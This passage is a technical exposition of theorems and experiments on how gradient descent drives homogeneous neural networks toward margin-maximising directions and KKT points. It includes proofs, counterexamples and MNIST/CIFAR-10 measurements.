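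Even if gradient descent avoids saddles, it could still converge to a local minimum, and both papers predict that a deep network has several, each with its own margin. Poggio and colleagues nevertheless call every one of these minima a "margin maximizer", and describe finding the conditions that lead to the best one as an important open problem. In that usage, a margin maximizer has the largest margin only among nearby directions. Qianli Liao, a co-author of that paper, made a stronger claim to MIT News, saying that ordinary gradient descent "induces the desired complexity control" on the normalised weights. But a local maximum of the margin could be far below the largest one, and the equations for ρₖ and Vₖ do not bound the difference.

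## The theorem for homogeneous networks: the margin rises and the direction converges

The separate equations for norm and direction did not show that the direction converges, or that the margin keeps rising when several examples compete for the gradient. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proved the margin result and part of the direction result, and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved the rest. Under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the loss is low enough, and the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. Neither paper proves that this KKT point generally has the smallest possible norm.

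### What the theorem assumes

In this section L is the order of homogeneity, so we write ℒ for the loss. Let R be the norm of all the weights together and u = w/R their direction. Let qᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ; w) be the output on example i times its label, and let q be the smallest qᵢ, which is the margin. Lyu and Li make four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous, so qᵢ(cw) = cᴸqᵢ(w) for every c > 0.
- The loss is of exponential type, such as the exponential loss ℒ = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ), the logistic loss or cross-entropy.
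- At some time t₀ the total loss is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the other two.
- Training follows gradient flow, or takes small enough steps on a network whose output is a smooth function of the weights.

A loss below the threshold guarantees separation, because a single misclassified example would contribute at least that much. The threshold is stricter than separation, though, because it applies to the loss summed over all the examples. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average cross-entropy has to fall below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, it was still about twice that after 4,000 epochs, long after the network had separated the data. The theorem therefore describes a very late stage of training. It does not explain how training reaches that stage, but it assumes nothing about the width of the network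 or its initial weights.

The gradient does not exist at the kinks of the ReLUs, so gradient flow needs a separate definition there. The usual substitute for the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential, which consists of all averages of the gradients arbitrarily close to the kink. The version of the theorem for finite steps requires outputs with continuous second derivatives, so it excludes ReLUs but allows, for example, cubed ReLUs.

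### A margin that cannot fall

The normalised margin q/Rᴸ can fall for a while, even in a linear classifier. Suppose the training set has 100 copies of the input (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1), all with label +1, and gradient flow starts at the weights (6, 6), where the exponential loss is 0.25. These weights already point along the diagonal, the direction with the largest normalised margin, but the 100 copies dominate the gradient and pull the weights away from it. By t = 1,000 the normalised margin has fallen from 0.707 to 0.533.

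Lyu and Li therefore follow a smoothed margin,

γ̃ = log(1/ℒ) / Rᴸ

In the same run, γ̃ rises from 0.163 to 0.468. By t = 10¹², the normalised margin has recovered to 0.651 and γ̃ has reached 0.634. Both tend to 0.707.

The two quantities are close when the weights are large. The loss is at least its largest term, e^(−q), and at most n times that term, so log(1/ℒ) lies between q − log n and q. Dividing by Rᴸ gives

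q/Rᴸ − (log n)/Rᴸ ≤ γ̃ ≤ q/Rᴸ

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, log n is 11. γ̃ could be as little as half the normalised margin if the smallest output is 22, but the two agree to within 1% if it is 1,100. For the logistic loss, the numerator becomes log(1/(e^ℒ − 1)), which is the output that would give a single example a loss of ℒ.

### Why the smoothed margin rises

Differentiating qᵢ(cw) = cᴸqᵢ(w) at c = 1, as before for a single layer, gives Euler's identity:

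w·∇qᵢ = L qᵢ

Under gradient flow dw/dt = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, so the norm obeys

R dR/dt = w·dw/dt = L Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)qᵢ ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ)

The inequality holds because every qᵢ is at least q, which is at least log(1/ℒ). Since ℒ is below 1, the right side is positive and the norm grows.

The velocity dw/dt has a radial part of size dR/dt, which lengthens the weights, and a tangential part of size R‖du/dt‖, which turns them. These parts are perpendicular, so

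−dℒ/dt = ‖dw/dt‖² = (dR/dt)² + R²‖du/dt‖²

Now take the logarithm of the smoothed margin, which is log log(1/ℒ) − L log R. Its first term rises at the rate (−dℒ/dt)/(ℒ log(1/ℒ)). By the inequality for the norm, this is at least L(−dℒ/dt)/(R dR/dt). Substituting the two parts of the velocity gives

d/dt log log(1/ℒ) ≥ L (dR/dt)/R + L R‖du/dt‖²/(dR/dt)

The first term on the right is the rate at which L log R grows, so it cancels, leaving

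d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ L ‖du/dt‖² / (d(log R)/dt)

The right side is never negative. If the weights grew without changing direction, log(1/ℒ) would grow by at least the same factor as Rᴸ. Changes in the weights' direction lower the loss further without increasing their norm, so they can only increase γ̃.

Lyu and Li describe the split into radial and tangential motion as similar in spirit to the analysis of Banburski and colleagues. But their proof allows any number of support vectors, and it never treats the norm as fixed. It compares the two motions as they happen, which becomes clearer if log R replaces time as the clock:

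d(log γ̃)/d(log R) ≥ L ‖du/d(log R)‖²

### How fast the loss falls and the norm grows

The same inequalities give the rates. Let Q = 1/ℒ. The loss falls at least as fast as the radial motion alone would lower it, so dQ/dt is at least L²(log Q)²/R². Since γ̃ never drops below its value γ̃₀ at time t₀, Rᴸ is at most (log Q)/γ̃₀. Therefore

dQ/dt ≥ L² γ̃₀^(2/L) (log Q)^(2−2/L)

and Q grows at least as fast as a constant times t (log t)^(2−2/L). A matching upper bound comes from the size of the gradient, since homogeneity keeps ‖∇qᵢ‖ below a constant times R^(L−1). Up to constant factors, then,

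ℒ ≈ 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and ‖w‖ ≈ (log t)^(1/L)

For L = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers. With L = 5, the norm grows by only about 15% as t goes from 10⁶ to 10¹². But Rᴸ grows like log t at every depth, so the gap between the smoothed and the normalised margin shrinks like (log n)/(log t).

The margin may rise very little, even though it never falls. In the earlier network with two paths, f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, training on the single input (1, 2) starts with almost all the weight in the worse path. The smoothed and normalised margins are equal because there is only one example. They start at 0.500, and the largest possible value is 1. When the loss has fallen to e^(−102), about 10⁻⁴⁴, they have reached only 0.505.

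### The KKT conditions

For a homogeneous network, the minimum-norm problem is to minimise ½‖w‖² subject to qᵢ(w) ≥ 1 for every example. As in the linear case, this is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin, since a direction with normalised margin m reaches margin one at norm m^(−1/L). A vector w that satisfies all the constraints is a KKT point if there are numbers αᵢ such that

w = Σᵢ αᵢ∇qᵢ(w), where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless qᵢ(w) = 1

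These are the linear classifier's KKT conditions with the gradients ∇qᵢ in place of the vectors zᵢ. If a small change δ in the weights does not lower any support vector's output to first order, then ∇qᵢ·δ ≥ 0 for each support vector, and so w·δ = Σᵢ αᵢ∇qᵢ·δ ≥ 0. At a KKT point, therefore, no small change can reduce the norm at a first-order rate while keeping the margin at one. A distant set of weights might still achieve the same margin with a much smaller norm.

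Homogeneity guarantees that every minimum-norm solution is a KKT point, whereas in some constrained problems a minimum can fail the KKT conditions. The guarantee holds because, by Euler's identity, moving outwards along w raises every support vector's output at the positive rate L.

The KKT conditions also make precise the self-consistency that came up with linearisation. Suppose w is a KKT point and a linear classifier uses the gradients ∇f(xᵢ; w) as its inputs. Euler's identity gives (w/L)·∇qᵢ(w) = qᵢ(w) ≥ 1, so w/L has margin at least one in this linear problem, with the same support vectors. Dividing the αᵢ by L shows that w/L also satisfies the linear KKT conditions, which guarantee that its norm is minimal. Therefore w points in the maximum-margin direction of the linear classifier obtained by linearising the network at w.

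### From moments of alignment to limit points

Gradient flow moves the weights along Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, which is a combination of the gradients with positive coefficients. A KKT point also requires that the weights point in the same direction as this velocity and that examples that are not support vectors have zero coefficients.

Let φ be the angle between the weights and their velocity. The tangential speed divided by the radial speed is tan φ, which is also the length of du/d(log R). The main inequality therefore becomes

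d(log γ̃)/d(log R) ≥ L tan²φ

The smoothed margin γ̃ cannot exceed the largest possible normalised margin, while log R grows without limit. If φ stayed above some fixed positive angle, γ̃ would eventually pass that maximum, so φ must come arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily late times. For example, suppose that L = 2 and that the loss falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²² while the norm doubles. The smoothed margin then rises by 10%, and φ must have been at most 15° at some moment in between.

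The multipliers αᵢ of the other examples go to zero because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the weights are rescaled to margin one, the KKT conditions require each αᵢ(qᵢ − 1) to be zero. Along the flow, this product is at most a constant times x e^(−x)/log(1/ℒ), where x is the amount by which the example's output exceeds the margin before rescaling. Since x e^(−x) is at most 1/e, the product goes to zero as the loss does.

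When φ and the loss are both small, the rescaled weights are thus an approximate KKT point, which satisfies the equation for w to within some ε and the condition on the αᵢ to within some δ. Lyu and Li prove that the flow passes through such a point for every choice of ε and δ, but they guarantee only that this happens by the time log R has grown by an amount proportional to 1/ε². Since Rᴸ grows like log t, the bound on t is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

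The proof describes the end of training using limit points, which are directions that the path approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. Suppose the path is very near a limit point, so late that γ̃ has almost stopped rising. Then φ must be tiny at some moment while log R grows slightly further. The direction cannot have moved far by that moment, because its speed relative to log R is bounded. Repeating this argument at later and later times gives a sequence of increasingly accurate approximate KKT points that converges to the limit point. A 2013 theorem of Dutta and colleagues then implies that the limit point, once rescaled to margin one, is an exact KKT point.

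### A direction that circles for ever

The proof shows that every limit point has the direction of a KKT point, but not that there is only one limit point. The main inequality bounds the integral of ‖du/d(log R)‖² over log R, whereas the length of the path is the integral of ‖du/d(log R)‖. If this speed were 1/log R, for instance, the first integral would be finite but the path would be infinitely long.

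Lyu and Li constructed a homogeneous function for which this happens. They adapted the "Mexican hat" function, a standard optimisation example of a smooth landscape whose valley spirals outwards towards a circle. Their version has three weights, and its output on every example is Rᴸ(1 − h), where h is the height of the hat at the point (w₁/R, w₂/R). Let r be that point's distance from the origin and θ its polar angle. The height is about e^(−1/(1−r²)) inside the unit circle and zero on it.

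If training starts on the curve θ = 1/(1 − r²), it stays there while r tends to 1, so θ goes to infinity. At r = 0.99 the angle is about 50 radians, or eight turns, and at r = 0.999 it is about 80 turns. Every direction on the limiting circle has the largest possible margin, so the margin converges although the direction does not. The problem would not be visible in the training loss, but the model's prediction on a new input could keep changing if it depended on the position on the circle.

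### How Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction converges

The spiralling valley oscillates infinitely often as it approaches the circle. Networks built from the usual layers cannot do this, and Ji and Telgarsky made the difference precise using o-minimal structures. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets that includes the solution sets of all polynomial equations and is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections. Every subset of the real line in the collection must be a finite union of points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to such a structure. The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points.

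Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure contains the exponential function. Sums, products, compositions and maxima of definable functions are also definable, so the same structure contains linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, as well as the exponential and logistic losses.

Definable functions satisfy a Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat they can be near a critical value. In the simplest case, where g is a non-negative function that gradient flow lowers to zero, there is an increasing function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0 and

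Ψ′(g)‖∇g‖ ≥ 1 wherever g is small and positive

So after Ψ stretches the values of g, the slope is at least one. For g(x) = x⁴, for example, Ψ(s) = s^(1/4) works. Along the gradient flow of g,

d/dt Ψ(g) = −Ψ′(g)‖∇g‖² ≤ −‖∇g‖

and ‖∇g‖ is the speed of the flow. The remaining path is therefore no longer than the current value of Ψ(g), which is finite. In the Mexican hat no such Ψ can exist, because a finite drop in height goes with an infinitely long path.

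Ji and Telgarsky apply this idea to g = a − γ̃, where a is the limit of the smoothed margin. They could not use the existing theorems, which either require analytic functions and so exclude ReLUs, or exclude the exponential function. Training also follows the gradient of the loss rather than that of γ̃, and the weights go to infinity. They proved two new inequalities, for the cases where the gradient of γ̃ is almost entirely tangential and where it is not. Together these show that, late in training,

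d(path length)/dt ≤ −c dΨ(a − γ̃)/dt

for some constant c. The path of directions that remains after a late time t₁ is then no longer than cΨ(a − γ̃(t₁)), so it has finite length and the direction converges. By the result about limit points, it converges to the direction of a KKT point. The normalised output on each training example converges too.

They also showed that φ itself tends to zero if the gradients of the outputs are locally Lipschitz, meaning that they do not change abruptly with small changes in the weights. Squared ReLUs meet this condition, but ReLUs do not. If the outputs have continuous second derivatives, the result holds even without definability. So in the Mexican-hat example, the velocity lines up with the weights even though their direction keeps circling.

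### What an earlier theorem had to assume

Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019) also proved independently, in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, that gradient descent on a homogeneous network leads to a KKT point, but they assumed much of what the later proofs establish.

| | Nacson and colleagues | Lyu and Li | Ji and Telgarsky |
|---|---|---|---|
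| Training method | Gradient descent | Gradient flow, or gradient descent on smooth networks | Gradient flow |
| ReLUs | Excluded | Allowed under gradient flow | Allowed |
| Loss goes to zero | Assumed | Proved, once below the threshold | Follows from Lyu and Li |
| Direction converges | Assumed | Not proved | Proved for definable networks |
| Each example's share of the loss converges | Assumed | Not needed | Not needed |
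| Support vectors' gradients are linearly independent | Assumed | Not needed | Not needed |

The last assumption fails whenever a support vector occurs twice in the data, because the two copies have the same gradient. It therefore fails in the three-input linear example, even though the direction there converges to the maximum-margin direction. The assumption about the direction can also fail, as the Mexican hat example shows.

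Later papers relaxed other premises. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves the same three conclusions, with the same growth rates, for approximately homogeneous networks, such as those with skip connections. It requires the loss to fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) proves the KKT conclusion about limit points for stochastic steps, if the normalised margin stays away from zero.

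### Margins measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2019 Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network on MNIST to see whether the margin rises in practice. They used stochastic gradient descent, so the theorem does not strictly apply. They removed the biases from every layer except the first, which makes the network homogeneous, and divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms. According to their analysis, a smoothed version of this normalised margin also never falls under gradient flow.

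With a constant step size of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin kept rising but was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. They then made the step size roughly inversely proportional to the loss, much like the normalised steps described earlier, and training became much faster:

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
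| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

The final loss is far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent, so they had to track its logarithm instead. The margin rose about 21-fold, as the theorem would suggest. It had more than doubled since epoch 935 and was still rising at the end, so its limit can't be estimated even from this run. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

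The larger margin made the network harder to fool. Lyu and Li measured how much an attacker must change an image to change its predicted label. This change must be at least the normalised output divided by the greatest rate at which that output can change with the input. Between epochs 38 and 935, resistance to larger changes improved steadily on both training and test images, but the five networks compared were almost equally resistant to small changes to test images. The normalised margin also rose in a version of VGGNet-16, a larger convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10.

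In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky plotted the normalised output on every CIFAR-10 training image for two networks. One was a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, without biases, which is homogeneous of order 5. The other was a standard DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because it has biases and skip connections. The curves for both networks levelled off as the loss fell to around 10⁻⁸. This is consistent with convergence, but it is weak evidence that the networks were near their limits, because in an MNIST experiment the margin grew 21-fold after the loss had already reached 10⁻¹⁰.

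They also trained a two-layer network with 10,000 squared ReLUs on points in the plane, where all of its predictions can be seen at once. The predictions changed considerably between the time the network first classified every point correctly and the end of a much longer run. The late stage of training that the theorem describes can therefore affect predictions, at least in a small problem.

### How fast the direction converges

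The proof that the path has finite length gives no rate, because it shows that Ψ exists without identifying it. Ji and Telgarsky listed rates among the open problems. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, found one for a very small case, a network with two ReLUs and fixed output weights,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

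trained on x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. Up to scaling, the minimum-norm problem has a single KKT point, which puts the decision boundary at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. They proved that, for almost every start with average exponential loss below 0.5, gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 approaches this distance at a rate of exactly the order 1/log t. This measures the position of the boundary rather than the direction of the weights.

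The mechanism is the same as in a linear classifier. Eventually each ReLU responds to only one of the examples, and training changes w₁ and b₁ by equal amounts, so w₁ − b₁ stays fixed. Likewise w₂ + b₂ stays fixed. The boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

where the numerator tends to a constant that depends on the start, and the denominator grows like log t. Suppose gradient flow starts from w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and zero biases. The boundary is then at 0, its best position, but training moves it away. It is at 0.111 when t = 10³, at 0.063 when t = 10⁶ and at 0.034 when t = 10¹².

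Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials from a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a small loss. By their calculation, the numerator tends to at least 1 in about 10% of such runs. In those runs, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, which takes a time of order e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of them, but their theorem covers only the two-neuron network.

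The direction can converge even more slowly in deeper networks. In the two-path network, the weights a in the worse path and b in the better path satisfy b = 0.01a² throughout training, so a/b = 10/√b. Since the output grows like log t and is eventually close to 2b², b grows like √(log t). The error in direction therefore falls like (log t)^(−1/4), so log t must grow sixteenfold to halve it.

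## Is the limit really a minimum-norm solution?

On a homogeneous network, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point. A linear classifier has only one KKT point, the minimum-norm solution, but a deeper network can have many with different norms. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) studied whether the KKT point that training reaches has the smallest norm in a range of architectures. It always does in some, but in others a slight change to the weights can reduce their norm without lowering the margin.

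A global minimum has the smallest norm of all weights with a margin of at least one, so it is a minimum-norm solution. A local minimum has the smallest norm only among such weights nearby. Every local minimum is a KKT point, but a KKT point may be neither kind of minimum.

### A KKT point that is not a local minimum

The simplest example is the earlier network with two separate paths,

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

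trained on the single input x = (1, 2) with label +1. Such a network is called diagonal, because each input coordinate has its own hidden unit and the first weight matrix is therefore diagonal. The constraint is u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂ ≥ 1, and the KKT conditions are

u₁ = αv₁, v₁ = αu₁, u₂ = 2αv₂, v₂ = 2αu₂

for some α ≥ 0, with the constraint holding exactly. The point u₁ = v₁ = 1, u₂ = v₂ = 0 satisfies them with α = 1. Its squared norm is 2.

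The minimum-norm weights use the other path. Since 2uv is at most u² + v², the output is at most ½(u₁² + v₁²) + (u₂² + v₂²), which is at most ‖w‖². An output of 1 therefore requires a squared norm of at least 1, and the weights u₂ = v₂ = 1/√2 with u₁ = v₁ = 0 attain this minimum.

The worse point is not even a local minimum. Raising u₂ and v₂ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.02 to both the output and the squared norm. The first path can then produce 0.98 instead of 1, so u₁ and v₁ can shrink to about 0.990, which lowers the squared norm by 0.04. Overall, the squared norm falls from 2 to 1.98. A smaller change also lowers it, but the reduction is proportional to the square of the change in u₂ and v₂, so the point still satisfies the first-order conditions.

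Vardi and colleagues reach this point by starting training there, since the second path never changes if its weights are exactly zero. Hardly any other starts lead to it. Under the exponential loss,

d(u₁ + v₁)/dt = e^(−f)(u₁ + v₁), d(u₂ + v₂)/dt = 2e^(−f)(u₂ + v₂)

while the differences u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂ shrink towards zero. Unless u₂ + v₂ is exactly zero at the start, it eventually outgrows u₁ + v₁, and the direction tends to the global minimum. The bad starts thus form a three-dimensional set in a four-dimensional space. This set has measure zero, so a random start avoids it with probability one, though a start near it can stay close to the worse direction for an astronomically long time, as the earlier calculation showed.

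### A ReLU that never switches on

With ReLUs, a random start can lead to a similar failure with positive probability. Vardi and colleagues take two hidden units,

f(x) = u₁ReLU(v₁·x) + u₂ReLU(v₂·x)

where v₁ and v₂ are now vectors, and train on the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both inputs, with u₁ > 0, and the second unit is active on neither.

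The second unit then never changes. The gradient for u₂ is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on both examples. The gradient for v₂ is proportional to the slope of the ReLU, which is also zero, because both of its inputs are negative. The first unit has to fit both examples alone. They pull v₁ in opposite horizontal directions, so its horizontal part stays bounded while its vertical part grows. As the norm of the whole network goes to infinity, the second unit's fixed weights become a vanishing share of it. Rescaled to margin one, the limit is

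v₁ = (0, 2), u₁ = 2, v₂ = (0, 0), u₂ = 0

with squared norm 8.

Again, a small change shortens the weights. Take v₁ = (0.01, 1.96), u₁ = 2, v₂ = (−0.2, 0) and u₂ = 0.2. The outputs are still exactly 1 on both inputs, but the squared norm falls to 7.92. The global minimum has a squared norm of 3.88 and gives each example its own unit, whose weight vector points in the direction of that example.

The two inputs are about 152° apart, so a randomly oriented unit is active on both with probability 28/360, or about 8%, and on neither with the same probability. If u₁ and u₂ are equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of failure is about 0.6%, including the case in which the units swap roles. The failure also occurs if the inputs change slightly. A wide network is very unlikely to start this way, because some of its units will almost certainly be active on just one of the two examples.

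The gap between the squared norms of the limit and the minimum-norm solution can be arbitrarily large. If the inputs are (1, δ) and (−1, δ), the limit has squared norm 2/δ, while the minimum stays close to 4. For δ = 0.01, the limit has squared norm 200, so its normalised margin is about 50 times smaller than the largest possible.

### What each architecture guarantees

The table gives Vardi and colleagues' results for the KKT point that gradient flow reaches once the loss is low enough. "Perhaps not local" means that, for at least one dataset and initialisation, the limit is not a local minimum.

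| Network | Linear units | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Global minimum | Perhaps not local |
| Two layers, some connections missing | Perhaps not local | Perhaps not local |
| The same, if no hidden unit ends with zero incoming weights | Global minimum | Perhaps not local |
| The same, if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every example | Global minimum | Local minimum, perhaps not global |
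| Two layers with shared weights, under the same condition | Perhaps not local | Perhaps not local |
| Three or more layers, some connections missing, under the same condition | Perhaps not local | Perhaps not local |

Fully connected linear networks have the strongest guarantee. Ji and Telgarsky showed that each layer's matrix approaches rank one and aligns with its neighbours, and that the product of the layers points in the maximum-margin direction. Vardi and colleagues combine this with Du and colleagues' result on balanced layers to show that no other weights with the same margin have a smaller norm. This follows because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and balanced layers have the smallest total norm for a given product.

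For two-layer linear networks with missing connections, the proof rewrites the problem as a convex one. Let pⱼ = uⱼvⱼ be the contribution of hidden unit j to the linear predictor. The weights that produce pⱼ have a total squared norm of at least 2‖pⱼ‖, with equality when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, as they do in the limit. The problem is then to minimise Σⱼ‖pⱼ‖ under constraints that are linear in the pⱼ. Because this problem is convex, any KKT point is a global minimum.

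The translation fails for units with zero weights. In the diagonal example, the convex problem is to minimise |p₁| + |p₂| subject to p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ 1. A solution to this problem cannot leave a path unused if that path gives more output per unit of |p| than the path in use, and the second path gives twice as much as the first. The original problem does not impose this condition at u₂ = v₂ = 0, because both gradients vanish there.

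The same argument covers ReLU networks if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every example. Small changes to the weights then cannot switch any unit on or off, so the KKT point is a local minimum. Larger changes can switch units, and a better solution may exist with a different pattern of active units.

When some ReLUs receive zero input, the limit may not be a local minimum of the norm, even if all the weights are non-zero. Vardi and colleagues train four ReLUs on the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all labelled +1, starting with each unit aligned to one input. By symmetry the units stay aligned, and the limit has squared norm 8. The global minimum has squared norm 5.66, with one unit for each pair of neighbouring inputs. At the limit, each unit is at its kink for the two perpendicular inputs. If all four units turn slightly, each also becomes active on one neighbouring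 input, so together they can fit the labels with smaller weights. Turning them by a small angle ε lowers the squared norm by about 8ε, a first-order saving. The earlier rule that no small change from a KKT point gives a first-order saving applies only where gradients exist. At a kink, the KKT conditions allow any average of the gradients on either side, which makes them easier to satisfy.

Vardi and colleagues proved a weaker property for every linear network, including those with shared weights. Each layer of the limit has the smallest norm that preserves the margin with the other layers held fixed. Reducing the norm of the weights without lowering the margin therefore requires changing at least two layers together. In the diagonal example, raising u₂ alone does not increase the margin while v₂ is zero.

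### With three layers, bad starts fill a positive volume

In the two-layer diagonal network almost every start leads to the global minimum. Add a third weight to each path, so that the output is u₁v₁s₁x₁ + u₂v₂s₂x₂, and keep the example x = (1, 2) with label +1. Let the three weights in the first path all equal a and those in the second all equal b. Gradient flow obeys

da/dt = a²e^(−f), db/dt = 2b²e^(−f)

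so 1/b falls exactly twice as fast as 1/a. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4 at the start. As 1/a falls from 1 to 0, 1/b falls only from 2.5 to 0.5. The first path grows without limit while b stays below 2, and the direction tends to the first path alone. The normalised margin there is half the largest possible one. With two layers and the same starting values, b = 0.4a², so the second path catches up once a reaches 2.5.

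This limit is a local minimum. Giving the second path weights of size δ adds 3δ² to the squared norm but only 2δ³ to the output, so for small δ the network needs a larger norm to produce the same output. Gradient flow can reach this limit without special starting values. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved a result for every local maximum of the normalised margin in any homogeneous network trained with the logistic loss. If the weights start large enough and their direction is close enough to that maximum, gradient flow converges to a direction with the same margin. Such starting weights fill a positive volume, so an argument that training avoids saddles cannot rule out a limit with a suboptimal margin.

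### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a global result by letting the number of hidden units go to infinity. Their network averages the outputs of m units,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ, x)

where wⱼ holds all the weights of unit j, and doubling wⱼ multiplies φ by four. Write wⱼ = rⱼθⱼ, with θⱼ of length one. The unit contributes (rⱼ²/m) φ(θⱼ, x), so the network depends only on how much "mass" rⱼ²/m lies in each direction θ. The output is linear in these masses, and their total is the average squared norm of the units. Choosing masses with a total of one to maximise the margin is therefore a convex problem, although training the weights is not.

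A finite network has units in only some directions and can lack a useful one. Chizat and Bach assume that the initial units cover every direction. Any direction that would raise the margin then starts with some mass, which grows faster than the rest, as the second path does in the two-layer diagonal network when it starts with u₂ + v₂ ≠ 0. Under this assumption, the limit of training is a global maximum of the margin. The initial weights still matter, because units that start identical stay identical and typically end at a worse solution.

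The theorem also assumes that the normalised distribution of mass and each example's share of the gradient converge, and Chizat and Bach leave both as open questions. It requires differentiable units, such as squared ReLUs. Their result for ordinary ReLUs replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and needs a further assumption that they call "arguably too strong". The theorem also does not give the width or training time that a real network would need. Ji and Telgarsky proved a version for finite networks under a similar covering condition, but according to Lyu and colleagues it requires a width exponential in the input dimension.

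In one experiment, Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on points in the plane, starting from very large weights. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution of the network linearised at its starting point. It moved to the maximum-margin solution of the full network only later, so a run stopped in between would have ended near the linearised network's solution instead.

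Widening a network does not remove its suboptimal KKT points. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, replace one hidden unit with several copies, scaling all the weights of each copy by a factor, with the squares of the factors adding up to one. With factors 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the two copies together have the same output and the same squared norm as the original unit. They prove that this splitting turns KKT points of the narrow network into KKT points of the wide one. If the original was not a minimum-norm solution, the wide version isn't either, because the wide network can also represent the narrow network's smaller-norm solution. For smooth losses, gradient flow that starts from a split network follows the narrow network's path exactly. But the copies must begin exactly parallel, which has probability zero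 when the units start in independent random directions.

### Symmetric data, and three examples that spoil the result

Lyu and colleagues proved a global result for two-layer networks of any width by restricting the data instead. Their networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 rather than replacing them with zero. A linear classifier must be able to separate the data, and for every input x the training set must also contain −x with the opposite label.

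On such data, every network with the largest normalised margin computes the maximum-margin linear function. Other KKT points exist, some with nonlinear boundaries and smaller margins. Lyu and colleagues proved that, under mild regularity conditions, gradient flow from small enough initial weights avoids these points with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) for m hidden units, or about 99.9% for 11 units.

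The proof starts with early training, when the weights are tiny, all outputs are near zero and every example counts about equally in the gradient. Each hidden unit then turns towards the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ or towards its negative, depending on its starting weights. After that, the network behaves almost exactly like a two-unit network, whose direction converges to the maximum margin. The proof works only if at least one unit turns each way. With m units, the probability that they all turn the same way is 2 × 2^(−m), which gives the bound.

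Without symmetry, the result can fail badly. Let w* be the unit vector in the direction of the maximum linear margin for some separable dataset. Lyu and colleagues add three examples, all labelled +1:

- Hw*, with H large
- εw* + Kz and εw* − Kz, where z is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, K is large and ε is small

Gradient flow from small weights then converges to a single leaky ReLU pointing along w*, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m). This solution has a linear decision boundary and a suboptimal margin. The example Hw* dominates the early gradient and turns the units towards w*. The other two examples are like the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) in the ReLU counterexample. They lie far out on opposite sides and close to the linear boundary, so one unit along w* gives them only small outputs, whereas a separate unit for each could give them large ones. Extra width does not help, since the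 lower bound on the probability increases with m.

Lyu and colleagues cite a result of Phuong and Lampert that every KKT direction has the largest margin when each training example, multiplied by its label, would itself be a perfect linear classifier for the whole training set. Few real datasets are likely to meet this condition.

### What small weights mean for the function

Even when training does find the smallest weights, the result depends on how the architecture turns weights into a function. Vardi and colleagues summarise what Gunasekar and colleagues showed for linear networks. In each case the network computes β·x for some vector β, and minimising the norm of the weights minimises some measure of the size of β:

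- In a fully connected network of any depth, it minimises the L2 norm of β.
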